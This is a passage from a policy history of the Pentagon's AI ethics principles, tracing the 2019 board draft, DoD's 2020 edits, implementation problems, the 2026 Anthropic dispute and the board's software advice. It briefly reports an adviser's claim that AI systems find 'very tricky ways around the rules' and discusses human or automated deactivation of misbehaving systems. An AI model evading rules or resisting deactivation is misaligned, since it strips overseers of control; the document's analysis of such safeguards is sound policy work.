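Under "responsible", the board described three layers of human responsibility. People who design, buy and test a system answer for that work. Commanders and operators answer for how they use the system in combat, which requires enough training and information to know how it behaves. Afterwards, military law can punish individuals, and international law can hold the United States to account. The board also warned that the government shields some defense companies from liability when their products harm third parties, which might encourage them to take more risks with AI.

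The board took the principle's key word, "appropriate," from the 2012 directive. American diplomats had defended the term at arms talks in 2016, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. The term gives the Pentagon wide discretion, and neither version says that a person must approve each strike.

DoD narrowed the principle. "DoD personnel" seems to leave out engineers at supplier companies, whom "human beings" covered. DoD also dropped "outcomes", which matters more. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had praised the board in *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) for holding people, not the AI, responsible for any outcome. Under DoD's wording, officers answer for how they develop and use a system. An officer who did both carefully could argue that they had met the standard even if the system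 went on to do something terrible. The added word "care" also shifts the focus from the results of people's conduct to the conduct itself. This rule is defensible, since war produces many outcomes that nobody controls, but it is weaker than the board's.

For the second principle, the board chose "equitable" over the usual term, "fair", because the military tries to make fights unfair in its own favor. It also wrote that DoD should want some bias, as in a targeting system that identifies enemy fighters better than it identifies other people. It expected the principle to matter most away from combat. A program that recommends people for promotion, for example, could learn from old records to repeat the prejudices of past promotion boards. The board cited a recruiting tool that Amazon had abandoned because it favored men.

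By replacing "avoid" with "minimize," DoD conceded that some unintended bias will remain. The board had made nearly the same concession in a footnote, saying that every system carries some bias from its designers' choices. Because DoD deleted the reference to harm, the adopted principle covers all unintended bias, whether or not it hurts anyone, but officials can no longer tell from it which biases to worry about most. Dropping "combat or non-combat" made no difference, because DoD stated separately that all five principles apply to both.

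### Understanding and testing

The board wanted AI systems to be "traceable," meaning that people could find out how a system came to behave as it did. Developers would record where their data came from, how they had cleaned it and what it was suitable for. Once a system was in service, DoD would keep logs of who had used it and why, and could test it regularly with invented cases to see whether its behavior had drifted.

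Here the adopted text is probably stronger than the board's. Shanahan pointed out that "relevant personnel" is a wider group than "technical experts". It would naturally include the officers who rely on a system. DoD also moved the obligation from the engineering profession to the systems themselves. The board had asked for an engineering discipline "sufficiently advanced" to produce understanding, whereas an auditor could check DoD's commitment one system at a time.

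DoD's version of the "Reliable" principle dropped two of the board's terms, "domain of use" and "robustness". In engineering, a domain of use includes the conditions in which a system should work. Software trained to spot trucks in desert footage may fail in snow, even though its use is the same. A robust system keeps working when conditions change or an enemy feeds it misleading data. DoD replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness", a familiar term in military testing that means roughly that a system does its job. Testers can measure robustness as part of effectiveness, but the principle no longer requires them to. The board had stressed that conventional tests are insufficient for some systems, especially those that continue to learn after the military starts using them.

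### The off switch

The last principle, "governable", caused the main argument at the October meeting. Danny Hillis, the computer designer, said that AI systems could behave in ways their designers found very hard to predict. He had tried to govern such systems and had seen them find "very tricky ways around the rules", as CSET's *Ethical AI standards for DoD unveiled at Georgetown* quotes him. He wanted an explicit principle requiring that a human be able to reliably deactivate every DoD AI system, according to Defense Daily (2019).

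The draft before the members, as printed in Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI*, provided only that systems should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed unintended behavior. Schmidt suggested a compromise in which either a human or an automatic mechanism could do this, and the board passed it. Hillis got the word "human" into the text, but because of the "or", a system with only an automatic cutoff would comply. McQuade told reporters afterwards that whether machines or people did the deactivating was "probably not as relevant" as the general principle.

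The board explained in a footnote that it went no further because the military already uses some weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* observed that the debate also seemed to be about whether systems would have to be slow enough for humans to intervene, which would often defeat their purpose. Medin described an automatic cutoff as separate hardware that supervises the software and prevents it from ever doing certain things.

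DoD then deleted "human or automated", leaving the sentence almost as it was in the draft before Hillis spoke. Air Force Times noted that this could be contentious. The practical loss is smaller than it looks, because the board's wording never guaranteed a human switch either. DoD also deleted "escalatory", a word arms control groups cared about because two countries' automated systems might react to each other faster than their leaders could step in. "Unintended behavior" still covers such a case, but only implicitly.

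Schmidt had told reporters in October that there was a line nobody should cross, which he described as "human control, human responsibility". In its supporting document, his board conceded that humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time, and neither version of the principles includes such a limit.

### The other recommendations

The board attached twelve recommendations to its principles:

1. Make the principles official and lasting through formal DoD policy.
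2. Set up an AI steering committee for the whole department, reporting to the deputy secretary.
3. Develop AI engineering as a discipline.
4. Train personnel in AI, from junior ranks to senior leaders.
5. Study how AI affects deterrence and escalation between countries.
6. Fund research on making AI results reproducible.
7. Define benchmarks for reliability, including comparisons with human performance.
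8. Improve the methods for testing AI.
9. Sort uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, moving quickly on mature, low-risk uses and cautiously on others.
10. Have the Joint AI Center assess whether DoD is applying the principles properly.
11. Fund a university research program on AI safety, security and robustness.
12. Hold an annual conference on the same subjects.

Esper carried out the core of the first recommendation by adopting the principles. He partly carried out the tenth. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, named the Joint AI Center as the "focal point" for coordinating the work, which is a lighter duty than assessing whether others have done it. Shanahan said that his teams would develop training measures and ways of reducing risk, which overlap with the fourth and ninth recommendations. He had also hired an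 AI ethicist, but the center had announced that plan before the board reported, so the hire can't be credited to the board. The announcement contained no decision on the steering committee, the research programs or the conference.

Shanahan also promised guidance on procurement, which the board had not asked for. None of its twelve recommendations concerned what DoD should require of suppliers in its contracts, even though the board had pointed out the risk of shielding suppliers from liability.

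### Why the Pentagon wanted principles

Of the reasons officials gave for the project, the best supported is that they wanted technology companies to work with DoD again. Marcuse told Defense One, before the drafting had really begun, that principles would "address a lot of the concerns that partners and potential partners have raised". The board listed better collaboration with universities and the private sector among its reasons for acting when it did. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles For Artificial Intelligence* reported that in February 2020 officials presented the principles as a chance to work more with non-traditional partners. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported Shanahan's claim that they were already helping to win back the industry's support. He may have been right, but other companies had already taken Google's place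 on Maven before DoD had any principles.

Reassuring the public was also an open aim. Gregg (2019) wrote in *Pentagon advisory board releases principles for ethical use of artificial intelligence* that the military hoped to convince skeptics it could use AI responsibly. McQuade said the public needed clarity about how DoD would use AI.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that the principles were meant to set limits. Marcuse did speak of being "circumspect and cautious where we need to be". But the board wrote in the conclusion to its main report, *AI Principles*, that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities". Esper's statement on adopting them began with the need to "accelerate the adoption of AI". Still, a rule that makes engineers test a system properly can both improve a weapon and protect civilians, and the board argued that ethics increases military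 effectiveness. An organization that believes this has little reason to write a rule that would require it to give something up.

### Critics and supporters

Suchman told PBS that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and that "appropriate" was open to a lot of interpretation. Her complaint is hard to answer from the text, because DoD did not say who would decide whether a level of judgment was appropriate or what would happen to a program that failed the test. Shanahan replied that the principles were broad on purpose, because technology changes and specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers. That is a good reason to leave out technical details but a weaker one for leaving out enforcement procedures, since a review board or a reporting duty wouldn't go out of date when the software did.

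Arms control groups also got no ban on any use of AI. The board answered that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons and those calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, whether or not they contain AI, and that its principles added to that law. Nuclear weapons were the easiest case for a ban. Two academics had recently proposed an AI-based system for launching American nuclear weapons, and the board noted in a footnote that Shanahan, the head of the Joint AI Center, and Robert Work had publicly said they personally opposed deploying one. But the board did not include a ban in its principles, even though the Arms Control Association had requested one and Shanahan seemed to agree with it.

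Supporters outside the board saw the principles as a start. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Comments to DIB on AI Principles for Defense* (2019), submitted before there was a draft, called the board's role "a critical next step". Brookings was warmer about the finished report, calling it a sign of good faith and singling out the proposal to sort uses by risk. The Center for a New American Security called the principles a milestone but thought the real challenge of putting them into practice was just beginning, a view fairly close to Suchman's. Most of these commentators had some connection with the project. The board had consulted Suchman and Klare, as well as an adviser at the Future of Life Institute and two senior figures at the Center for a New American Security. The consultation was commendably broad, but as a result few assessments from the time came from complete outsiders.

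### What the advisers contributed

The principles meet the test of adopted text because the board published first and DoD kept its five labels, their order and many of its phrases. Deasy also officially credited the board, saying that its recommendations "led to the adoption" of DoD's principles. It is less clear how many of the ideas came from Silicon Valley. The phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" came from a Pentagon directive. The board chose the word "traceable" to match principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued with American approval in May 2019. Officials also helped with the draft for more than a year. DoD's own AI strategy promised guiding principles, and Congress had told it in 2018 to develop ethical policies for AI, so it would probably have produced something similar without the board, perhaps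 later and with less public discussion. The clearest contribution traceable to board members is the phrase "human or automated", which they agreed on in front of an audience and DoD removed.

Of the twelve members who voted, Schmidt, Medin, Hillis and Kurt DelBene of Microsoft had ties to companies at the time. All four could vote because the principles almost certainly counted as broad policy. The board's version was stricter than DoD's on outcomes, robustness and deactivation, and government lawyers made most of the changes. This is evidence against the suspicion that industry authors kept the text vague to spare suppliers.

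No contract depended on the principles. If they made engineers more willing to do military work, every technology company that sells to the Pentagon stood to benefit, including Google and Microsoft. The recommendations offered a more specific benefit to universities, which employed several of the members who voted. Carnegie Mellon, McQuade's employer, already had a range of DoD contracts, including one to run the Software Engineering Institute, according to Inside Defense's *DIB kicks off public debate over AI principles for the U.S. military* (2019). Carnegie Mellon and many other universities could have competed for the research program in the eleventh recommendation.

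## What the principles changed in offices and contract terms, 2020 to 2026

The five AI ethics principles committed DoD to a way of working but put no duty on any company. A supplier has to do what its contract requires, and DoD guidance enters a contract only when a program office copies it into the requirements or a contracting officer turns it into a clause. Jack Shanahan, head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, promised guidance on procurement when DoD adopted the principles in February 2020. For most of the next six years, officials mainly wrote guidance for other officials. Department-wide contract terms for AI came in 2026, and they limited what suppliers could forbid the military to do.

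### Worksheets at the Defense Innovation Unit

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's buying office for commercial technology, was the first office to act on the principles. In March 2020 it began trying them out on several of its own AI prototypes, according to its *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). It published the resulting guidelines on 15 November 2021. They consist of worksheets with questions that vendors, their military partners and the unit's program managers "must" address about how a system is planned, developed and deployed.

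Vergun, in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, quoted Jared Dunnmon, who led the technical side of the unit's AI work, calling the guidelines a "step-by-step framework" for companies and officials. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021) described them to contractors more mildly, as a way to gauge whether a program was in line with the principles. Both descriptions are probably right. Companies in the unit's projects had to answer the questions on the worksheets, but there was no passing score, and a vendor could explain how it would monitor its system for misbehavior without guaranteeing how the system would behave. The guidelines applied only to the unit's own projects, so a company selling AI directly to the Navy might never have seen a worksheet.

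### A plan with 64 lines of effort

The rest of DoD started later. In May 2021 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles and set six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out, covering governance, the trust of the people using AI, the product and buying cycle, requirements, the wider AI community and the workforce. The Responsible AI Working Council, made up of officials from across DoD, dates from the same month. It resembles the steering committee the Defense Innovation Board recommended in 2019, but the board wanted a committee reporting to the deputy secretary, and the council works at a lower level. The resemblance alone does not show that Hicks took the idea from the board.

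CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* said in 2022 that the principles were "not quite sufficient" to guide everything from development to operations. DoD next tried to fill the gap with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022. It divided the six tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices, including those that would build tools for applying the principles at each stage of a system's life. One of the first tasks the military services and defense agencies finished was naming an official to lead responsible AI work.

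A new office supervised the plan. In December 2021 Hicks had created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), a title also used for the officer's staff. Four organizations merged into the office, including the Joint AI Center, which had been DoD's "focal point" for the principles for only two years (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024). Hicks's memorandum made the CDAO the "senior official responsible" for integrating data, AI and digital work (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under the 2022 pathway, the CDAO writes the policy on responsible AI, and the services and agencies must find their own staff and funding to carry it out.

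The CDAO also published the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Toolkit*, which guides project teams through assessments and documents for comparing their projects with the principles. The assessments are "tailorable", so two teams using the toolkit can check different things.

| Step | Who had to act | Effect on a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines, 2021 | Vendors and officials in the unit's projects | Had to answer the questions, with no set result |
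| Deputy secretary's memorandum, 2021 | DoD officials | No direct duty |
| Implementation pathway, 2022 | DoD offices, for the lines of effort assigned to them | No direct duty |
| CDAO toolkit, 2023 | Project teams using it | Advice, unless a contract required an assessment |

Turning a principle into a contract term is possible but laborious. For "reliable", a clause could limit how often image-recognition software mistakes civilian trucks for military ones in desert, snow and fog, and let DoD withhold payment if the software exceeded that limit. For each type of system, somebody would have to choose the error rate, assemble the test images and pay for the testing.

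Three years after Shanahan's promise, DoD still had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no timeline for producing any, according to a GAO finding that Breaking Defense reported in 2023. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) was still urging federal agencies to collect the lessons of their AI purchases and apply them to the next ones.

### Whether ethics kept companies away

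Pentagon officials had hoped the principles would bring technology companies back to military work, which assumed that ethical objections were keeping them away. For his doctorate at the University of Adelaide, Andrew Bowne asked business decision-makers at AI firms why they did or did not want DoD as a customer (*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, 2023). Bowne was a military lawyer assigned to a joint Air Force and Massachusetts Institute of Technology program on AI.

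Bowne first surveyed executives at firms of different sizes, ages and locations, with varying experience of military work. The survey included questions on how much ethics mattered in developing AI, whether respondents trusted DoD to use AI ethically, and whether they were comfortable with DoD using their technology for lethal purposes. He then interviewed some respondents to find out why they had answered as they did.

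Bowne concluded that firms found DoD an attractive customer despite its contracts. He ranked contract law and buying procedures among the biggest obstacles. Firms disliked fixed requirements and regulations not found in the commercial market, and they wanted quick awards and room to negotiate. On this evidence, simpler contracts would have attracted more companies than a better statement of principles would have.

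Ethics could still matter. Bowne questioned people who make business decisions, whereas the revolt against Project Maven at Google came from its staff, and an executive can be comfortable with a contract that engineers will resign over. He also recommended that DoD develop an ethical framework with industry, universities and international partners, so he evidently did not think the 2020 principles were enough. Still, his results undercut the idea that ethical objections were the main barrier between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon.

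### What GAO found in October 2026

The Senate committee report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill called for GAO to review how DoD was implementing its responsible AI guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, defines Responsible AI as the approach that puts the principles into practice, so the principles were still formally in force. GAO found that the CDAO had supported Responsible AI work since 2022 but faced problems with collaboration and staffing.

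A 2023 memorandum authorized ten responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during a reorganization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). That reorganization had begun in August 2025, when DoD made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

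CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the pathway's 64 lines of effort as incomplete, almost four years after DoD issued it. The count is a rough measure of progress, because naming a responsible AI lead counts the same as developing a new testing method.

The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) mentions two of the competing tasks that GAO linked to the gap, a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. During the gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the pathway, and the Air Force, which was building its own oversight structure, struggled to get information on other components' practices. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter defining its duties or meeting schedule. FACA bars outside advisory committees from meeting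 without a charter. The gap began before the change of administration in January 2025, so the new leadership cannot have caused it, though the vacancies persisted under that leadership.

GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands between June and August 2025, mostly while the council was dormant, and asked each about one use of AI. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself. EconoTimes gives these results:

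- all ten had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to;
- six had identified operational risks, and four had not;
- seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any;
- four reported no requirements for their system that matched the responsible AI tenets.

The last result matters most for contracts, because a supplier has little reason to build to the tenets if a system's requirements include nothing from them. GAO warned against generalizing from the ten cases, a small sample of the 378 that DoD had reported by February 2026. That total was probably an undercount.

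Two of the written answers describe problems that more staff alone would not fix. One Air Force response cited a lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of industry partners' proprietary models. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel are supposed to understand the AI they use. If a supplier treats that information as a trade secret, DoD has to buy access to it or write disclosure into the contract. The Marine Corps reported that responsible AI tools were not available in classified settings.

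GAO recommended that DoD write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing. DoD agreed to both by email, and GAO set no date for completion. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out older GAO recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

### The Super Intelligence Office

In November 2026, a month after GAO reported, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, traces the change to a September executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on websites and in letters, reports and job titles. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that its programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted".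 The order does not change existing regulations either, since that would take an act of Congress.

The redesign of the office's website may matter more, because outsiders can no longer learn from it who leads the responsible AI work, or whether anyone does. By late November its leadership page listed only Stanley and a principal deputy, Andy Mapes, where earlier versions had named other officials. Spokespeople declined to confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the command software that Palantir built and the Pentagon's best-known AI program. "Who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail," said Savan Kong, a start-up founder who had been DoD's first chief experience officer. Companies want to know whom to sell to, and the "responsible" principle also depends on identifiable people answering for AI systems.

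### The January 2026 strategy

While the council and its staff struggled, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave "Responsible AI" a different meaning. On 9 January 2026 he signed three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. One of them, the AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), orders every part of DoD to become "AI-first" and starts seven projects to set the pace. One project is to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading commercial models. The law firm Holland & Knight advised contractors on the practical consequences of the memoranda in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

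Hegseth put speed first, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not behave as people intend. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. The AI ethics principles rest on an earlier secretary's memorandum, so in theory the board could waive requirements that officials had built on them.

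The memorandum's passage on Responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth ordered DoD to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to use models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a supplier's rules on what customers may do with its model. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's buying chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The CDAO had to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

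Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying. He set a second primary criterion, that vendors' newest models reach the military within 30 days of public release. Two months of safety testing after public release would therefore count against a supplier.

The memorandum does not mention the five principles, and its public text credits no advisory committee. The new clause is meant for every AI services contract, so it reaches much further than the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets. It also takes away one means by which vendors could prevent the possible harm that the worksheets made them think about.

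In June 2026 Trump applied a similar policy to the whole national security establishment. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

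The presidential memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, holds commanders accountable and forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. It also restores the word "robustness", which DoD had cut from the Defense Innovation Board's text in 2020, and defines it to include performance outside a system's intended conditions. But Trump, like Hegseth, did not refer to the 2020 principles.

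### Anthropic's two limits

The "any lawful use" clause set off a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology of the dispute based on a later court opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept an "all lawful uses" term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Trump and Hegseth then accused it of endangering national security.

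The Pentagon argues that laws and elected officials already limit what the armed forces may do, and that a company adding its own limits takes a share of decisions nobody elected it to make. It also worries about supply, because a commander who has built a plan around a model needs to know that its maker will not withdraw or alter it halfway through. The appeals court later accepted a version of this worry, finding that DoD "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

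Anthropic did not object to military work in general but wanted assurances against two uses. Amodei argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. Agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The surveillance point is central to the disagreement because software that could turn such records into profiles of millions of people might count as both a lawful use and mass surveillance. On weapons, the main American restriction is a DoD directive, which a secretary can rewrite, and Trump's June memorandum ordered it updated within 90 days.

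The strength of each side's argument depends on the remedy. DoD could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought another company's model, and Anthropic would have had little reason to complain. Instead, on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March DoD's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The measure also keeps other defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so companies with no part in the dispute may have to change their software.

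### The rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because DoD had relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In late March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order that a court can make before deciding a case if the side asking for it is likely to win. In August the court found the designation it was reviewing unlawful. According to Huamani, the judge concluded that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the department's views on the use of AI.

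The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that DoD had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk of the type the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the two courts applied different laws, one designation could be struck down while the other remained in force, and DoD could keep removing Claude.

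On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, with all its active judges sitting if necessary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the company's warning that the government could punish other American firms for refusing Pentagon demands.

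Some legal commentators think the petition has a good chance. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different sort of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive, and predicts that the full court will probably rehear this one. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

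### Whether the principles of 2020 played a part

There is no sign that the AI ethics principles influenced either side's position. The principles do not appear in Hegseth's strategy or Trump's memorandum, and Anthropic's two limits came from its own terms of use.

The wording of the principles also could not have settled the argument. None of the five mentions surveillance. On weapons, the "responsible" principle requires DoD personnel to exercise "appropriate" judgment, a word that came from the Defense Innovation Board. Hegseth could say that a fully autonomous weapon meets this standard if officers judged carefully before releasing it. Anthropic could reply that a weapon without a human decision for each strike falls short of any appropriate level of judgment.

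The "governable" principle gives DoD, but not suppliers, the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, and DoD can keep that ability under a contract that also forbids certain uses. The "reliable" principle is the most relevant to the dispute. If DoD had to test each system for its defined uses, testers could check Amodei's claim that models were not ready for autonomous weapons. An agreed test would have given the two sides a narrower question to argue about than who has the right to decide. The officials best placed to propose such a test worked for the CDAO, whose responsible AI staff had seven vacancies that February.

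The Pentagon's attitude to suppliers changed between 2018 and 2026. When Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, DoD asked technology leaders for ethics principles that might win companies back. In 2026 a company wanted to stay and keep two restrictions, and DoD classified it as a security risk. One likely reason is that the Pentagon had more suppliers to choose from, so it had less need to reassure any one of them. In his strategy, Hegseth assumes there are several competing suppliers of leading models.

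A firm limit in the principles might not have survived either. DoD had already removed wording from the board's draft in 2020, and a later secretary could have repealed the rest. But if the board had recommended a ban on some autonomous weapons and DoD had kept it, Anthropic would at least have been asking DoD to follow its own policy rather than accept a supplier's.

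## The board's advice on new offices and software buying

The Defense Innovation Board (DIB) also advised the Pentagon on which offices to create and how to buy software. This advice reached official documents faster than the AI ethics principles reached contracts. But many others were asking for the same changes, so the board's own contribution is harder to identify.

### The proposal for an AI center

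The board issued its first recommendations in interim form on 5 October 2016. One called for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" inside DoD to advance applied research in AI, according to *JAIC*, a note by the AI policy research group GovAI. Three weeks later, in the first official act that credited the board, Defense Secretary Ash Carter accepted the goal but not the organization, which was the main thing the board had asked for. He announced a virtual center instead, and said in his *Remarks on "The Path to an Innovative Future for Defense"* (2016) that it would not be "a new brick-and-mortar institution". Around the time Carter left office in January 2017, officials were again planning a center and trying to arrange a meeting of companies, defense laboratories and universities, Federal News Network reported.

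The idea of an AI center resurfaced in public in April 2018, when Eric Schmidt, the board's chair, testified to the House Armed Services Committee. He spoke as a private citizen, not for the board or for Alphabet, where he was a director. *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018) described a center that would coordinate AI work and lend expertise to the armed services, which would run their own projects. It would mostly adapt technology already on sale and leave research to existing laboratories. A day later Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, said his staff were working out who should lead an AI center and where to put it, according to Military Times' *Pentagon developing artificial intelligence center* (2018). DoD had counted 592 projects that used some AI, and Griffin did not want a center to hold up small ones that were nearly finished.

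On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, signed the memorandum that created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He was not related to Jack Shanahan, the general who later ran it. He put the center under Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, rather than Griffin. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that the center would supply common standards, tools, shared data and expertise. The services had to coordinate with Deasy on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year but kept control of smaller ones. DoD told Congress that the center would cost about $1.7 billion over six years, according to Futurism.

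This division of labor is close to the one Schmidt had described ten weeks earlier, but it is also a common way to organize a technical office, and Griffin's staff were already at work when Schmidt testified. Schmidt had hoped DoD would set up the center with one or more universities, but Shanahan promised only to coordinate with academics.

Robert Work, the previous deputy secretary, credited the board. He told Breaking Defense that it had recommended a center nearly a year and a half earlier and that he wished DoD had moved faster. Work was still deputy secretary for six months after the board's vote. Schmidt claimed less credit for the board, saying in October 2019 that it had "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" the center, according to CSET.

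DoD would probably have created some central AI office without the board. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and analysts at CNA, a military research organization, told Breaking Defense that the new center was largely a response to China. In August 2018 Congress ordered DoD to name a senior official to coordinate its AI work. The board had proposed a central AI office before either of these events.

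Google gained little directly. The center's first big project was Maven, which Google was leaving despite projecting that its $9 million contract could grow to $250 million. But Schmidt told Congress that AI "is not achievable without modern commercial cloud computing" while DoD was preparing its huge JEDI cloud tender. Google sold cloud computing, though most engineers would have agreed with him.

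### Why software was hard to buy

Schmidt used most of his testimony to criticize the Pentagon's buying rules. He called the requirements process "the single greatest barrier to rapid technological advancement". Officials can spend years listing everything a system must do. Companies then bid for the contract, and the winner delivers the system once it meets every item. This can work for an aircraft carrier, which changes slowly and lasts for decades. Software is usually outdated within two years, according to Schmidt, so users may receive a program that meets every requirement but no longer suits their work.

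The budget is another obstacle. Congress grants separate sums, which officials call "colors of money", for research and development, for buying equipment, and for running and maintaining it. A team that updates an application every week may write a new feature on Monday, send it to more bases on Wednesday and fix a bug on Friday, and each task could need a different type of money. Officials also have to estimate the split long before they know which tasks will come up. Schmidt wanted managers to be able to move money between the categories within weeks.

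Supporters of reform say these rules kept out companies with good products. A firm that already sells a program cannot easily bid to build a different one from a list of requirements, and many of these firms will not hire compliance staff for one customer. Andrew Bowne's survey of AI companies supports this view.

The best example of the alternative was Kessel Run, the Air Force programming unit that grew out of the refueling tool for the air operations center in Qatar. By April 2018 more than 70 airmen had trained with it, and they were releasing new features every week. But Kessel Run did this under the old rules, with a lot of effort and some protection from senior officers. Schmidt also thought that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) owed its success at least as much to its culture and independence as to its special contracting powers, which would limit how much new rules could help.

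### The 2019 software study

In the defense authorization act signed on 12 December 2017, Congress ordered the DIB to study software buying, but the board's members struggled to get started. Murray wrote in *Making It Hard to Help* that the Pentagon can make it extremely difficult for advisory committees to function. He called the study itself an example of a "self-denial of service attack", a term based on a method of disabling websites.

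Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon and Richard Murray, an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology, led *Software Is Never Done*, a study published on 3 May 2019. The study's other four members were Milo Medin of Google; Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the nonprofit Code for America; and two venture investors, Gilman Louie and Trae Stephens. Stephens had also co-founded Anduril, a start-up that sells to the Pentagon.

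The study made ten main recommendations and sixteen others. It asked Congress and DoD to create a buying process designed for software and to pay for software from a single budget item. It recommended that DoD have a first version of software in use within six months and improve it every three months. For ordinary office functions such as accounting, it advised DoD to buy commercial software unmodified "in nearly all circumstances" and change its own procedures to fit.

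The members admitted that little of this was new. They wrote that a Defense Science Board study of 1987 "pretty much said it all". In 2000 the Defense Science Board reviewed 134 earlier recommendations on software and found that DoD had carried out very few. In 2009 it recommended a separate buying system for information technology, which is the core of the DIB's first recommendation. A panel created by Congress had meanwhile advised DoD to buy readily available products much as private companies do.

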